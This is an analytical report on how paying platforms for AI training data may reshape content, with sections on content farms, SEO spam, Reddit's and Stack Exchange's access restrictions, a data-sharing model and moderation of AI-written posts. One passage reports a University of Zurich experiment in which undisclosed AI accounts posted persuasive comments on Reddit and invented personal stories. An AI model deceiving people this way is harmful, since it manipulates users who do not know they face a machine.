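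Demand Media was very exposed to a change like this. Search engines brought in about 40% of its page views in the second quarter of 2010, and Google's advertising arrangements supplied 26% of its revenue in the first half of that year. In its annual report for 2011, the company said Google's changes had caused a "substantial reduction" in visits from Google, mainly to eHow, where traffic began falling in the second quarter. Google searches still brought in 54% of eHow's page views that year.

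Demand Media then changed how it produced content. In Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011), one former writer said that "titles were drying up". The company warned investors that freelancers might leave because it might offer fewer of their usual assignments. It also put more money into video. Within the year, then, a change in Google's ranking affected which articles the company commissioned, although Google had no contract specifying what the company should write.

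Despite Panda, Demand Media reported record revenue for 2011 from both of its businesses (Demand Media, 2012). One likely reason is that it had already published over three million articles on eHow, which could keep earning money at little extra cost. But for the second quarter of 2014, the company reported a loss of $14.3 million, compared with a profit of $1.1 million a year earlier. Panda might have contributed to that loss, but many other things could have gone wrong in the intervening three years.

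### Search spam after Panda

After Panda, publishers continued to practise search engine optimisation (SEO), which means designing pages to rank well in search results. The most detailed recent measurement is in *A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). The team collected results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 product-review queries, such as "best headphones". They repeated this every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*.

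Bevendorff and colleagues found that pages that ranked higher in search results were on average more heavily optimised, carried more affiliate links and showed signs of poorer writing. An affiliate link earns the site a commission when a reader follows it and buys something. 404 Media reported in *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* that only a small share of the product reviews on the web used such links, but most of the high-ranking ones did. The researchers found that ranking updates, especially Google's, improved the results for a while before optimised pages returned.

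The difference between high-ranking reviews and reviews in general suggests that the money affects what people see much more than it affects the web as a whole. Readers could therefore see mostly commercial reviews even if most reviewers had never thought about search engines. An AI system that relied on top search results would have the same problem.

The study does not show that affiliate income made the writing worse. Sites that earn commissions can afford to hire people to optimise their pages, so income, ranking and style could be correlated without one directly causing the others. Product reviews are also an unusually commercial subject. A single year of data cannot show whether results were better before 2022.

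*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a wider question over a slightly later period, during which Google completed three core updates and two spam updates. These updates did not have a large effect on the average quality of the websites in Google's results, but only 35.7% of the pages returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared for the same query in March 2024. The study scores whole websites, so it could miss the page-level spam that Bevendorff and colleagues looked for, and its averages may hide larger changes for some queries.

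It may since have become harder for outsiders to measure search results. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that Google has served altered results to suspected rank-tracking software since September 2026, with social sites and forums replacing some of the tracked sites. Tracking companies' estimates of the share of affected pages range from 5% to 20%. If the reports are right, recent tracking data could exaggerate how prominent forums are in search.

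### Payment rules on YouTube and Quora

Demand Media chose its own topics and hired its own writers, while Reddit and Stack Overflow can only influence what independent contributors do. Earlier cases of platforms paying their contributors may therefore be a closer guide.

YouTube shares advertising revenue with the people who upload videos. For several years, creators could insert extra advertising breaks only in videos at least ten minutes long. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used this rule to study how advertising affects what creators make. Channels with many advertisements also differ from those with few in subject, skill and audience, so comparing them directly would not isolate the effect of advertising. Kerkhof therefore combined the ten-minute rule with YouTube's November 2015 launch of a new tool for inserting breaks. Together, the rule and the tool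 changed how much advertising was possible for reasons unrelated to any one creator's plans.

Kerkhof's study covered more than 15,000 German YouTubers and over a million videos. According to a summary of the study, being able to insert more ad breaks led YouTubers to cut the mainstream share of their videos by about 20 percentage points and make more niche videos instead. For example, a YouTuber whose videos had been 50% mainstream would drop to 30%.

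The payment rule seems to have made videos more varied, even though popular subjects attract more viewers. Kerkhof attributes this to viewers' dislike of advertisements. Someone who makes the same videos as everyone else will lose viewers by adding more breaks, because the viewers can easily switch. A creator with an unusual subject has fewer competitors and can show more advertisements. Many viewers would welcome the variety, although they also had to sit through more advertising.

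The rule probably affected the length of videos too, although Digiday reported that some creators made longer videos because they believed YouTube's recommendations favoured watch time. That would encourage longer videos in general, but it would not explain why so many ended just after the ten-minute mark, a pattern PremiumBeat described. YouTube later lowered the threshold to eight minutes. The ten-minute rule is a simple example of the sudden jumps in payment that some versions of Reddit's dynamic pricing would create.

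The question-and-answer site Quora took a more direct approach by paying selected users to ask questions through its Partner Program, which launched in about 2018. Users received part of the advertising revenue from each question for a year, according to HackerNoon's *What's the Business of Quora*. The company reasoned that more useful questions would lead to more good answers, according to an invitation that Caldecott posted on a writers' forum (*Quora*).

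Quora's partner programme paid people for asking questions but not directly for answering them, although good answers provide most of the value on a site like Quora. A partner could earn more by posting many questions that people were likely to search for, whether or not the partner wanted to know the answers. A marketer's guide, *Quora Partner Program*, advised readers to choose timeless subjects that people would look up on Google "over and over". This is very close to Demand Media's method, except that volunteers wrote the answers.

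Quora closed the English version of the programme on 1 September 2022 but kept it running in many other languages, according to TechCrunch's *Quora is shutting down the English version of its Partner Program* (2022). The payments gave partners a clear reason to ask more questions, and the guide shows that at least one marketer understood which kind paid. But this evidence is much weaker than Kerkhof's, because it doesn't compare questions from before and after the payments, or from partners and other users. Quora might also have attracted many of the same questions as it grew.

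### How far the comparison with licensing holds

Search advertising changed content quickly partly because almost anyone could start a site, add advertisements and earn money without asking a search engine for a contract. AOL and Yahoo both ran competitors to Demand Media, and publishers that ignored search risked losing readers to those that did not. Flat-fee licensing involves a few large sellers, so competition spreads successful tricks between sites much less.

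The table sets out the main differences. The last column describes usage-based payment as it might work if it became common.

| | Search advertising | Flat-fee licensing | Usage-based payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can earn | Almost any site with advertisements | A few large platforms and publishers | Potentially any site, through services such as TollBit and Cloudflare |
| What earns money | A visit or a click on an advertisement | Access to the whole collection | A fetch, crawl or citation |
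| When the seller learns what pays | Soon after publication | At renewal, often years later | Soon after publication, if the buyer reports use |
| What outsiders know about prices | A lot, because they can look up keyword rates | Very little | A lot for posted prices, little for private contracts |

Under flat fees, all four differences weaken the comparison. Demand Media could calculate the return on each quarter's articles and change its titles accordingly, which Reddit cannot do under a flat fee. A Reddit user who wanted to write for Google's AI team would know even less about what it valued most.

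The amounts also differ. Demand Media got about a third of its 2011 revenue from Google's advertising arrangements, while Reddit gets about 5% of its revenue from everything outside advertising. A company that gets a third of its revenue from one source will watch much more closely what that source rewards.

Usage-based payment would remove much of the difference in timing and in what earns money. If many small sites could also join, the competition that helped content farms spread would return. Whether the farms returned too would depend on costs. At Kelly's illustrative price of $0.002 per call, a $15 article would need 7,500 fetches to cover the writer's fee, slightly more than the 7,000 page views AOL wanted from each story. Few articles on obscure subjects would reach that. But if software could write a page for one cent, five fetches would cover the cost. A content farm built around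 AI payments would therefore probably use machine-written text, so the cost of human writing would no longer limit how many pages it could publish.

Even then, Reddit would have less control over what people wrote than Demand Media, which decided what its writers could work on. Reddit could encourage certain subjects or pay contributors, as Quora did, but it could not issue a list of titles.

Google shared in the advertising revenue from eHow, so it earned money from pages its own search team might have preferred to rank lower. It eventually acted against low-quality sites, presumably because bad results could drive people away from its search engine. An AI developer that pays for a useless page, by contrast, loses the fee and may also give its user a worse answer. Developers should therefore be quicker to filter out bad sources, provided they can recognise them. If they can't, a publisher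 could collect a fee every time a chatbot used an article that was fluent but wrong.

Duplicate pages might also be less profitable. Demand Media could publish several versions of its credit card article because different wordings brought in different searches. A system that recognises when two questions mean the same thing has less use for a second version, so payment per fetch might reward people for covering new subjects, much as advertising seems to have done on YouTube. But marketers who want a chatbot to recommend a product may gain from repeating a claim in many places, and some already plant posts on forums for this purpose. They earn their money from sales, so a developer could not stop them just by refusing to pay for duplicates.

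## Closing open access to the archive

Before 2023, anyone with modest programming skills could copy most of Reddit or Stack Exchange for free. Both companies have since closed many of the ways to do this or attached conditions to them. This strengthens their position in licence negotiations, but a site losing visitors or struggling with automated traffic might do the same even if it had no data to sell.

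### The first restrictions

In 2023 Reddit began charging for its API, which hurt app makers and researchers. Christian Selig, who made Apollo, an app for reading Reddit, calculated that the new prices would cost him about $20 million a year, and shut the app down that June. Thousands of subreddits went private in protest. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an independent archive of its posts that many academic studies had used, and later restored access only for moderators.

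The charges did not stop crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. In mid-2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers may visit, to exclude crawlers whose operators had no agreement with it. New Reddit posts then stopped appearing in Bing and some smaller search engines, but still appeared in Google. Reddit denied that this was connected to its Google contract. It said some search companies would not make enforceable promises about how they would use its content, including for AI. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so the change mainly affected companies that chose to respect it.

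At the time, Reddit promised continued access for researchers and for the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine saves dated copies of web pages. In August 2025 it began limiting the Wayback Machine to Reddit's homepage, saying that AI companies had been taking posts from the archived copies. That reason is plausible, since companies blocked from crawling Reddit could get the same posts from an open archive. But the limit also stopped the Internet Archive from saving new discussions for everyone else.

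Stack Exchange took a milder approach. For years it had released a "data dump", a downloadable copy of its public posts, through the Internet Archive. It stopped the releases in 2023 and resumed them after contributors protested. In July 2024 it moved the downloads to its own site and added a condition against using them to train language models. Critics argued that the condition conflicted with the posts' Creative Commons licence, which forbids extra restrictions on reuse. However, the company's main sanction for breaking the condition was to refuse future downloads, which limits access to its own service. Contributors have reposted copies of the dump elsewhere, as the licence allows. Stack Exchange has therefore made its archive less convenient to copy, but it has much less power than Reddit to stop copies from circulating.

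### Reddit's closures in 2026

Reddit went much further in 2026. The table combines announcements quoted in *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026), *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026), and the blog post *Reddit RSS feeds recent rate limiting and solution*.

| Date | What Reddit did or scheduled |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Announced that it would require a login for the JSON versions of its pages, which software can read easily |
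| July 2026 | Required a login for Old Reddit, the site's simpler, older design |
| 31 October 2026 | Stop accepting new requests for API access |
| 13 November 2026 | Stop supporting RSS feeds |
| 12 January 2027 | Begin cutting off apps that have not registered |
| March 2027 | End the remaining public API access |

Developers can move their apps to Reddit's Developer Platform, and Reddit has offered some of them funding to do so. But Reddit told people who follow subreddits through RSS that "there is no replacement", according to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026). Companies with existing licensing agreements keep their access.

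Reddit's stated reason for most of these changes is scraping, the automated copying of pages without permission. The feeds seem to be part of the problem. Open RSS, a service that itself provides feeds, concedes in *Go easy on the feeds, Reddit* that badly built feed readers can behave just like the bots Reddit is fighting, and that millions of requests could strain even a large site. It still expects the abuse to continue after the feeds close. Jeff Johnson, a software developer whom Tsai quotes, asks why Reddit did not simply tighten its existing limits on how often a program can fetch a feed.

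The blogger Cole K (2026) compared Old Reddit with the newer design in a small experiment, described in *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*. The newer design loaded about five times as much data and showed only 25 comments by default, compared with 200 on Old Reddit. Cole K could still get comments from the newer design without much trouble, but did not try to collect them in bulk. Closing Old Reddit therefore probably makes scraping slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

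### The plan for a mainly logged-in Reddit

On 29 October 2026, Huffman announced that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience". For two decades, visitors had been able to read almost all of the site without an account. The change affects most of the audience, since 76.8 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors (59%) were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026).

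Reddit planned to start testing before the end of the year in countries it did not name outside the United States. It would then use the results to plan a gradual wider release. Fischer reports that one measure of success will be how many visitors create accounts. Reddit does not seem to have changed the plan since.

Logged-out visitors will still see the homepage, and anyone who arrives from a search engine or a shared link will still see the linked post. The company has not decided what else will stay open. Posting, commenting and voting already require an account. Users will not have to give their real names, and the app will have a private browsing mode for reading only.

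Several commenters worried that a login prompt would block them whenever they looked up a single answer. Huffman replied that one-off visitors from searches and links were not the main target, but that Reddit would have to test where to set the limit.

Keeping linked posts open limits how well the plan can prevent scraping. Every Reddit post has its own link, so a scraper that already had a list of links and could pass for an ordinary visitor might still collect many posts, though it would have more trouble finding new ones by moving from page to page. If Reddit's only aim were to protect the data, it would presumably close the linked posts too.

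Huffman gave four reasons for the change: a better experience for users, a better advertising business, safety regulation and protection of Reddit's data. On data protection, he wrote that "access to Reddit's data corpus has to be intentional" and that most unauthorised copying happened through logged-out pages. *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026) points out that he gave no figure for this. Huffman added that licensing would continue because commercial deals let Reddit decide what the data is used for and how it is presented.

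### How far licensing explains the login plan

The plan easily meets the timing condition, because Reddit announced it while its first licensing contracts were nearing their end and its talks with Google were unresolved. But the idea seems to be older than the contracts. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, users noticed in December 2019 that Reddit had put comment threads behind a registration wall, apparently as a test. This was more than three years before Reddit announced charges for its data.

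Reddit's stated motive also partly fits. Huffman linked the login plan directly to licensing, and told Fischer that two things had overcome his personal attachment to the open internet: stopping scrapers had become more urgent, and Reddit had become so large that people needed personalised feeds.

It is less clear whether the change serves data buyers more than readers. Licensed developers already have access, so they gain mainly because competitors may find it harder to get the same posts for free. Some readers will get better recommendations, while others will no longer be able to browse the site without an account. Reddit probably gains the most, through advertising and a stronger negotiating position.

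The plan fails the last condition, because Reddit had enough reason to do this without any data customers. Its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Fischer that logged-in users are about five times as engaged as logged-out ones and see more advertisements. If advertising revenue is proportional to engagement, Reddit breaks even when it loses four logged-out visitors for each one it persuades to log in. The real ratio is probably less favourable, because people who sign up reluctantly may use Reddit less than people who chose to join. But a 6% increase in Reddit's advertising revenue would bring in more than all its other income, including licensing.

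Reddit also has less to lose by requiring visitors to log in if Google is going to send fewer of them anyway. Reddit's daily total was 130.3 million in the third quarter, the same figure that eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* gives for the second. Between the two quarters, logged-out visitors fell by about 900,000 and logged-in users rose by about the same number. *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (Southern, 2026) reports Huffman's complaint about Google's chatbot-style search. The falling traffic alarmed investors, and the shares dropped 18% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters.

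Heer finds only two of the three reasons Huffman gave Fischer believable, but does not say which. All three seem believable, but the advertising reason could have been enough by itself. Licensing probably made the plan more attractive and may have brought it forward. It explains the closure of the JSON pages and the public API better than it explains the plan, because software uses those routes and Reddit is keeping them open for paying customers. Server costs and spam bots could also explain those closures. All of these changes concern access, so they are not evidence that Reddit has altered the posts to suit AI developers.

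### When a firm gains by sharing part of its data

A company that wants to sell data may not want to sell all of it. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models this choice as a game between a firm that produces content and an AI developer that competes with it for users. The firm first chooses what fraction α of its data to share. The developer then chooses how much data x to buy from outside experts, where α + x cannot exceed 1.

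A user wants one piece of information and goes to the firm only if the developer has not obtained it from either source. The firm's share of users is therefore

T = (1 − α)(1 − x).

The developer gets the rest. Let m be the price the developer pays the firm for each unit of data and c the cost of each unit from experts. For simplicity, suppose that winning every user is worth 1 to either side. The payoffs are

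Firm: T + mα

Developer: 1 − T − cx − mα

Each extra unit of expert data brings the developer 1 − α more users and costs c. This gain shrinks as the firm shares more data, because expert data overlaps with what the developer already has. The developer therefore buys as much expert data as it can if α is below 1 − c, and none otherwise.

Knowing this, the firm compares two strategies. It can share 1 − c, just enough to make expert data not worth buying, and keep the remaining users. Or it can share less and let the developer fill the gap with expert data. In that case x = 1 − α, so the firm's payoff is α(1 − α) + mα, which is highest when α = (1 + m)/2. The table gives the firm's best choice at a price of m = 0.2.

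| Cost of expert data (c) | Firm shares | Developer buys from experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.32 | 68% | nothing |
| 0.9 | 10% | nothing |
| 1 or more | nothing | nothing |

When expert data is very cheap, the firm cannot profitably keep the developer from buying it, so the firm sells part of its own data and accepts the competition. When expert data is moderately priced, the firm sells enough of its own that the developer doesn't need any. When expert data costs more than the extra users are worth, the firm withholds all its data and keeps its audience. It would sell everything only if m were above 1, because its data would then earn more than its audience.

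The firm may even pay the developer to take its data. In an example from Taitler and colleagues, c is 0.32 and m is −0.1, so the firm pays the developer 0.1 per unit. It still shares 68% and gets a payoff of 0.252. If it shared nothing, the developer would buy everything from experts and the firm's payoff would be zero.

Wong told Fischer that nothing was comparable to Reddit's collection of human experiences. If so, the collection is expensive to replace, and under the model Reddit should share little of it unless the price is also high. Reddit licenses its posts but is tightening access to them, which would be consistent with the model but also with simple bargaining over renewal.

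The model takes the price as given and assumes that the developer must buy whatever the firm offers. In the simple version above, the developer would refuse if it could, because paying for the firm's data always leaves it worse off than if the firm had shared none. Taitler and colleagues find that paid deals can benefit both sides in a version where the two sources overlap less. The model also leaves out unpaid scraping, which matters more for Reddit. If anyone can copy 80% of an archive for free, its owner can't choose to share only 10%. Closing the archive gives the owner that choice, which is valuable even if the owner intends to sell.

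### Lawsuits and the case against free scraping

Reddit has also gone to court. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, alleging that the company's bots had kept visiting the site after Anthropic said they had stopped. That October it sued Perplexity and several data-scraping companies, accusing them of collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results. A login page alone would not prevent this kind of collection, because Reddit wants people who arrive from Google to be able to see the linked posts. If courts ruled such copying lawful, Reddit would have a stronger reason to hide posts from search engines too.

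The platforms' best argument is that free scraping harms the communities that write the posts. Scrapers add to the cost of running the site while chatbots draw visitors away from it, and a forum with fewer visitors will probably attract fewer new contributors, leaving less for the next model to learn from. Licences can also protect contributors. For example, Reddit notifies its licensed customers, but not scrapers, when users delete posts, so that those customers can delete their copies too.

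Heer objects that Reddit is not restricting access out of respect for its contributors and will not pay them. That does not refute the argument, because contributors may still benefit if licensing money keeps the site running. But Reddit now makes large profits from advertising, so the case that its communities depend on licensing money is weaker than it would be for a small forum.

### What restriction does to the data

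Closing the archive leaves fewer copies outside the platform's control. If Reddit or one of its users edits or deletes a post, an earlier independent copy may be the only way to find out what the post originally said. Pushshift and the Wayback Machine used to provide many such copies. Some copies of old posts will survive, but the record of new posts increasingly depends on Reddit.

Reddit's limits on automated access make it harder for outsiders to check how the site is run. When moderators remove a post, its text and other details often can't be recovered, so researchers studying removals have to record posts as they appear. That requires the kind of automated access Reddit is closing. Reddit can give approved researchers other ways in, but it then decides who examines its moderation and what they can see. If Reddit began to shape content for data buyers, outsiders would have more trouble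 detecting it.

The restrictions may also change who posts. Johnson said that losing RSS would mean leaving Reddit and closing a support subreddit for Johnson's software. People who read through feeds or Old Reddit are probably more technical than the average user, so losing them could weaken some of the discussions most useful to AI developers. But a login requirement might turn some silent readers into contributors, as Huffman hopes. If Reddit publishes how many new account holders in its tests go on to post, that could help show which effect is larger.

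Paid access gives an advantage to developers who can afford it. A large company can buy a live feed, while a university group or a new company may have to rely on old copies. Companies that scraped Reddit before the restrictions also keep what they took, so the new rules hurt later developers most. A few companies that can afford a licence may increasingly decide which recent posts models are trained on, using data that almost nobody else can inspect.

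## Moderation: what is removed, kept and labelled as human

Moderation changes which posts a platform has to sell. An AI developer paying for a forum's data would want the forum to remove spam and machine-written text. Chatbot answers add little for a company that already has a chatbot, and training on them can pass one model's mistakes to the next. Contributors dislike spam too, but the developer would also want good answers to stay online, which conflicts with some contributors' wish to be able to withdraw their own work.

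Licensing money goes to the company and not to volunteer moderators, so a rule the moderators wrote is weak evidence that the money is shaping content, even if the rule suits a buyer perfectly.

### Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written answers

Volunteer moderators banned ChatGPT answers from Stack Overflow on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. They called the ban temporary because they did not think they had the right to impose a permanent rule over a weekend. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the ban was still in force in July 2026. It covers everything except the text on users' profiles, and contributors may not use a chatbot to reword an answer they wrote themselves.

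The moderators' main reason was that chatbot answers were often wrong but looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce. Spotting the errors could take an expert's careful reading, and people were posting thousands of these answers. The moderators therefore decided to sanction users who posted them, even if a particular post would otherwise have been acceptable.

Data buyers would presumably welcome this rule, but it came more than four months before Stack Overflow announced that it would charge AI developers. It was also very popular with contributors. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule's announcement received 5,249 more upvotes than downvotes, a record for the network's policy discussions.

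The ban may have changed what people wrote. *Unraveling the Impact* compares changes in the language of Stack Overflow answers with changes on Reddit over the same period, and finds that the answers changed after the ban. The comparison removes trends that affected both sites equally. But the ban followed ChatGPT's release so closely that their effects are hard to separate if ChatGPT affected programmers' questions more than Reddit's conversations.

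### The 2023 moderator strike

On 29 May 2023 Stack Exchange privately told moderators across its network to stop suspending people for posting AI-written text. It published the full instructions two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023). The company had run AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly classified 32% as machine-written. Requiring two detectors to agree reduced the error rate to about 12%.

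Even a false-positive rate of 12% could produce mostly false accusations. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 answers are machine-written and that two detectors together catch 80 of them. They would also flag 12% of the 900 human answers, or 108, so more than half of the flagged answers would be human.

The company also worried about bias. It cited research in which detectors misclassified 45–80% of writing by non-native English speakers. On its own sites, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. One commenter objected that people in some countries might use chatbots more, which the company's comparison could not rule out.

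Under the new instructions, moderators could act only if the author freely admitted using AI or had pasted in something that gave it away, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. They could still suspend people for repeatedly posting bad answers. The ban formally remained, but moderators could hardly enforce it, and Scholtz and colleagues describe the change as a reversal.

*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that moderators said they had relied mainly on their own judgement. If so, the detectors' error rates do not show how often the moderators were wrong. The company argued that people had learned what AI writing "sounds like" partly from bad detectors, but it gave no error rate for human moderators.

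The moderators went on strike on 5 June. Four days later their open letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including over 100 from the network's 538 elected moderators, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). During the strike, spam often stayed online for half an hour or more. In August the two sides agreed that moderators could remove a post if it showed one strong sign of AI writing or several weaker ones.

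AI was only part of the dispute. Wu and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many interviewees traced their distrust to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015. The company had also paused its data dump and planned to charge for its API. Another interviewee said many people accepted charging commercial users but objected to withholding the data from researchers. Wu and colleagues had contacted 195 people, and those who agreed to talk may have felt more strongly than the rest.

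The strike is poor evidence that licensing made Stack Overflow protect human writing, because the company relaxed enforcement weeks after announcing that it would sell its data. Licensing could still have contributed to that decision if the company cared more about the number of new posts than about who wrote them. A buyer can easily count posts but would struggle to tell which ones people wrote, because the detectors are so unreliable. However, a site losing contributors already has reason to avoid driving newcomers away with false accusations, and nothing in the published instructions concerns data buyers.

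### Deleting answers after the OpenAI deal

Ben, the user who reported a seven-day suspension, was one of many who protested against Stack Overflow's 2024 deal with OpenAI. The deal prompted "a slew of suspensions", according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. Some users replaced their answers with gibberish or changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in rollbacks, which restore an earlier version of a post. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reported that moderators said the posts belonged to a collective work and that authors could delete them only in exceptional cases.

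According to Stack Exchange's guide to deletion, users cannot delete an answer they wrote once the asker has accepted it, and they can normally delete only five of their posts a day. The daily limit exists to prevent "rage quitting". Removing even one useful post may count as vandalism. Someone who regrets a post can have their name taken off it, but the licence they gave when posting is irrevocable.

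That version of the guide dates from December 2024, so it cannot show which limits applied before the deal, but older discussions are more useful. In April 2012, *Allow moderators to undo vandalism edits with a single click* already covered how to reverse users' defacement of their own posts. One contributor thought it disrespectful to stop people from deleting everything they had written, and another replied that it was no longer the user's content. In 2022, moderators on the network's home-improvement site suspended a user who had overwritten old answers in a dispute unrelated to AI.

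Stack Overflow therefore does not seem to have created its policy on defacement to protect the content OpenAI was buying. It may have enforced the policy more harshly. Staff reportedly told moderators on at least one site to suspend first offenders for 30 days without a warning. But restoring hundreds of posts takes volunteers a long time, so a large protest could have led to the same instruction without a licensing deal.

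There is a good case for keeping the answers, because other programmers rely on them and deleting a question also deletes the answers that other people wrote. But many contributors accepted an irrevocable licence expecting it to protect a free public archive that credited them. The same licence now prevents them from withdrawing work that the company sells for AI training, so a rule can affect contributors in a new way without being reworded.

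A platform can license its data without restricting deletion as much as Stack Overflow does. Reddit, for example, passes its users' deletions on to licensed customers. Stack Overflow's stricter approach probably has more to do with its long-standing aim of building a permanent reference work than with licensing.

### How contributors reacted

Scholtz and colleagues, most of them at the University of Galway, followed Stack Overflow's public discussions from April 2023 to July 2025, focusing on reactions to four company announcements. The net score in the table is upvotes minus downvotes.

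| Announcement | Views | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 |
| ChatGPT integration | 23,820 | −216 |
| 2025 developer survey | 13,306 | −131 |

The announcements drew 328 comments and related questions and answers. Scholtz and colleagues closely read 81 of them, all by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, a level that about 9% of active users reach. They sorted the complaints into five themes: attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. They then checked their reading with software that classifies topics and sentiment.

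Excluding neutral reactions, 98% of reactions about attribution were negative, as were 99% of those about compensation and 84% of those about autonomy, which included consent. Reactions about trust and representation were also negative. One popular comment complained that "we are literally curating Google’s data set for free".

These percentages don't measure how Stack Overflow's users felt in general, because people who object to an announcement are more likely to reply to it. The votes are slightly better evidence. Relative to views, the two partnerships drew about twice as much net disapproval as the other announcements, which suggests that contributors disliked the partnerships in particular as well as AI in general. However, many people who viewed the pages could not or did not vote.

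Scholtz and colleagues do not claim that the deals caused people to leave. But experienced contributors do much of the editing and sorting of answers, so losing a few of them could reduce the quality of the data. During the strike, moderators and other users closed noticeably fewer questions.

Contributors who want to leave have few good alternatives. Some went to Codidact, a non-profit question-and-answer site, but it is much smaller. One of Wu and colleagues' interviewees, who helped set up a new site, concluded that "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." A platform can probably ignore many objections from contributors who have nowhere comparable to go.

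### Reddit's labels and human checks

On 25 March 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would label accounts that use automation within its rules as "App" and ask some suspicious accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that the label would appear on account profiles from 31 March, with a separate version for bots built on Reddit's Developer Platform.

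Reddit said the human checks would be rare. The simplest check uses a passkey, a login method that usually requires someone to touch a device or look at its camera. A passkey suggests that a person is present, but not that each account belongs to a different person (PPC Land, 2026). Reddit was also considering World ID, which uses biometric scans to tell individuals apart without recording their names. Reddit would use government identity documents only where the law required them. It might restrict accounts that failed a check.

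Huffman also said that Reddit removed an average of about 100,000 accounts a day. Reddit was already removing accounts, so the figure does not show that it had become stricter. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many bots Reddit missed, because removals can rise when more bots arrive as well as when Reddit catches a larger share of them.

The policy does not stop people from posting text that a chatbot wrote. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Huffman calling this "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". Individual subreddits can still ban it.

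This exception matters for the licensing explanation because a developer buying training data cares who wrote the text, while an advertiser mainly cares whether a person sees the advertisement. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer still sees it. Checking that a person runs an account, but not who wrote its posts, therefore suits advertisers better than data buyers. It also does little to stop a human marketer from planting product recommendations. The labels would help a developer exclude permitted bots from its training data, but Reddit could have given them to licensed customers without showing them to everyone.

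### Other reasons for Reddit's policy

The human checks stem from an experiment that became public in April 2025. Researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,800 comments, according to *Reddit to tighten user verification system*. The researchers reported that the AI was more persuasive than human commenters.

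Users were furious that nobody had told them they were arguing with machines. The software developer Willison (2025) was particularly upset that the bots could invent personal stories. Willison also questioned the result, because being able to make up a life story may give any arguer, human or machine, an advantage over an honest one.

Huffman then announced that Reddit would need to know whether users were human and, in some places, whether they were adults. He wanted "to keep Reddit human and to meet evolving regulatory requirements", according to Social Media Today. *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human like AI bots* reports that at least nine US states and the United Kingdom had passed age-verification laws by then. These laws do not require Reddit to identify bots, but a company that must build age checks anyway may find it cheaper to add checks that users are human.

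Social Media Today also traces the 2026 labels to the outcry over the experiment. The labels alone would not have exposed the Zurich bots, since researchers running a secret experiment would have been very unlikely to register them. The human checks might have caught the bots, unless the researchers had completed the checks for them.

LevelFields, an investment research firm that advertised on Reddit, sued the company in 2024, alleging that automated clicks had inflated its advertising costs. A judge dismissed the case that December, ruling that Reddit's contract did not require it to prevent billing for fraudulent clicks. PPC Land notes that Reddit's 2026 policy did not change its separate controls on advertising fraud. Still, removing bots from the site leaves fewer to click on advertisements.

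Bots can also ruin a forum for its readers. Engadget blames bot spam for the failure of a relaunched version of Digg, an older link-sharing site. Reddit would want to avoid that even if it had never sold data.

Licensing probably added to these reasons. A member of a Reddit investors' forum wrote that "the entire value of Reddit data" lay in human opinions, and Reddit's managers presumably know that buyers agree. But Reddit had been licensing its posts for more than a year when the Zurich experiment became public, and Huffman's plan for human checks came only after the outcry. The policy has clear benefits for readers and advertisers, so it fails the test for shaping.

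### Heated, offensive and legally risky posts

None of these policies targeted heated arguments or offensive posts, so they provide no evidence of how licensing affects such content. In theory, licensing could lead platforms to remove more or less of it.

Advertisers generally do not want to appear beside abuse, which gives a platform a reason to remove it. A developer buying training data can filter out posts it does not want, but it cannot recover posts that the platform has removed and left out of the data feed. It may want some abusive posts, for example to train a system that recognises abuse. Licensing for training could therefore make a platform slightly more willing to keep offensive material, or at least to keep a copy for data customers after hiding it from readers. Huffman has described Reddit's product as "messy, opinionated, sometimes great, sometimes not, but always real", although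 he wrote this in a post to users, not a sales pitch to developers.

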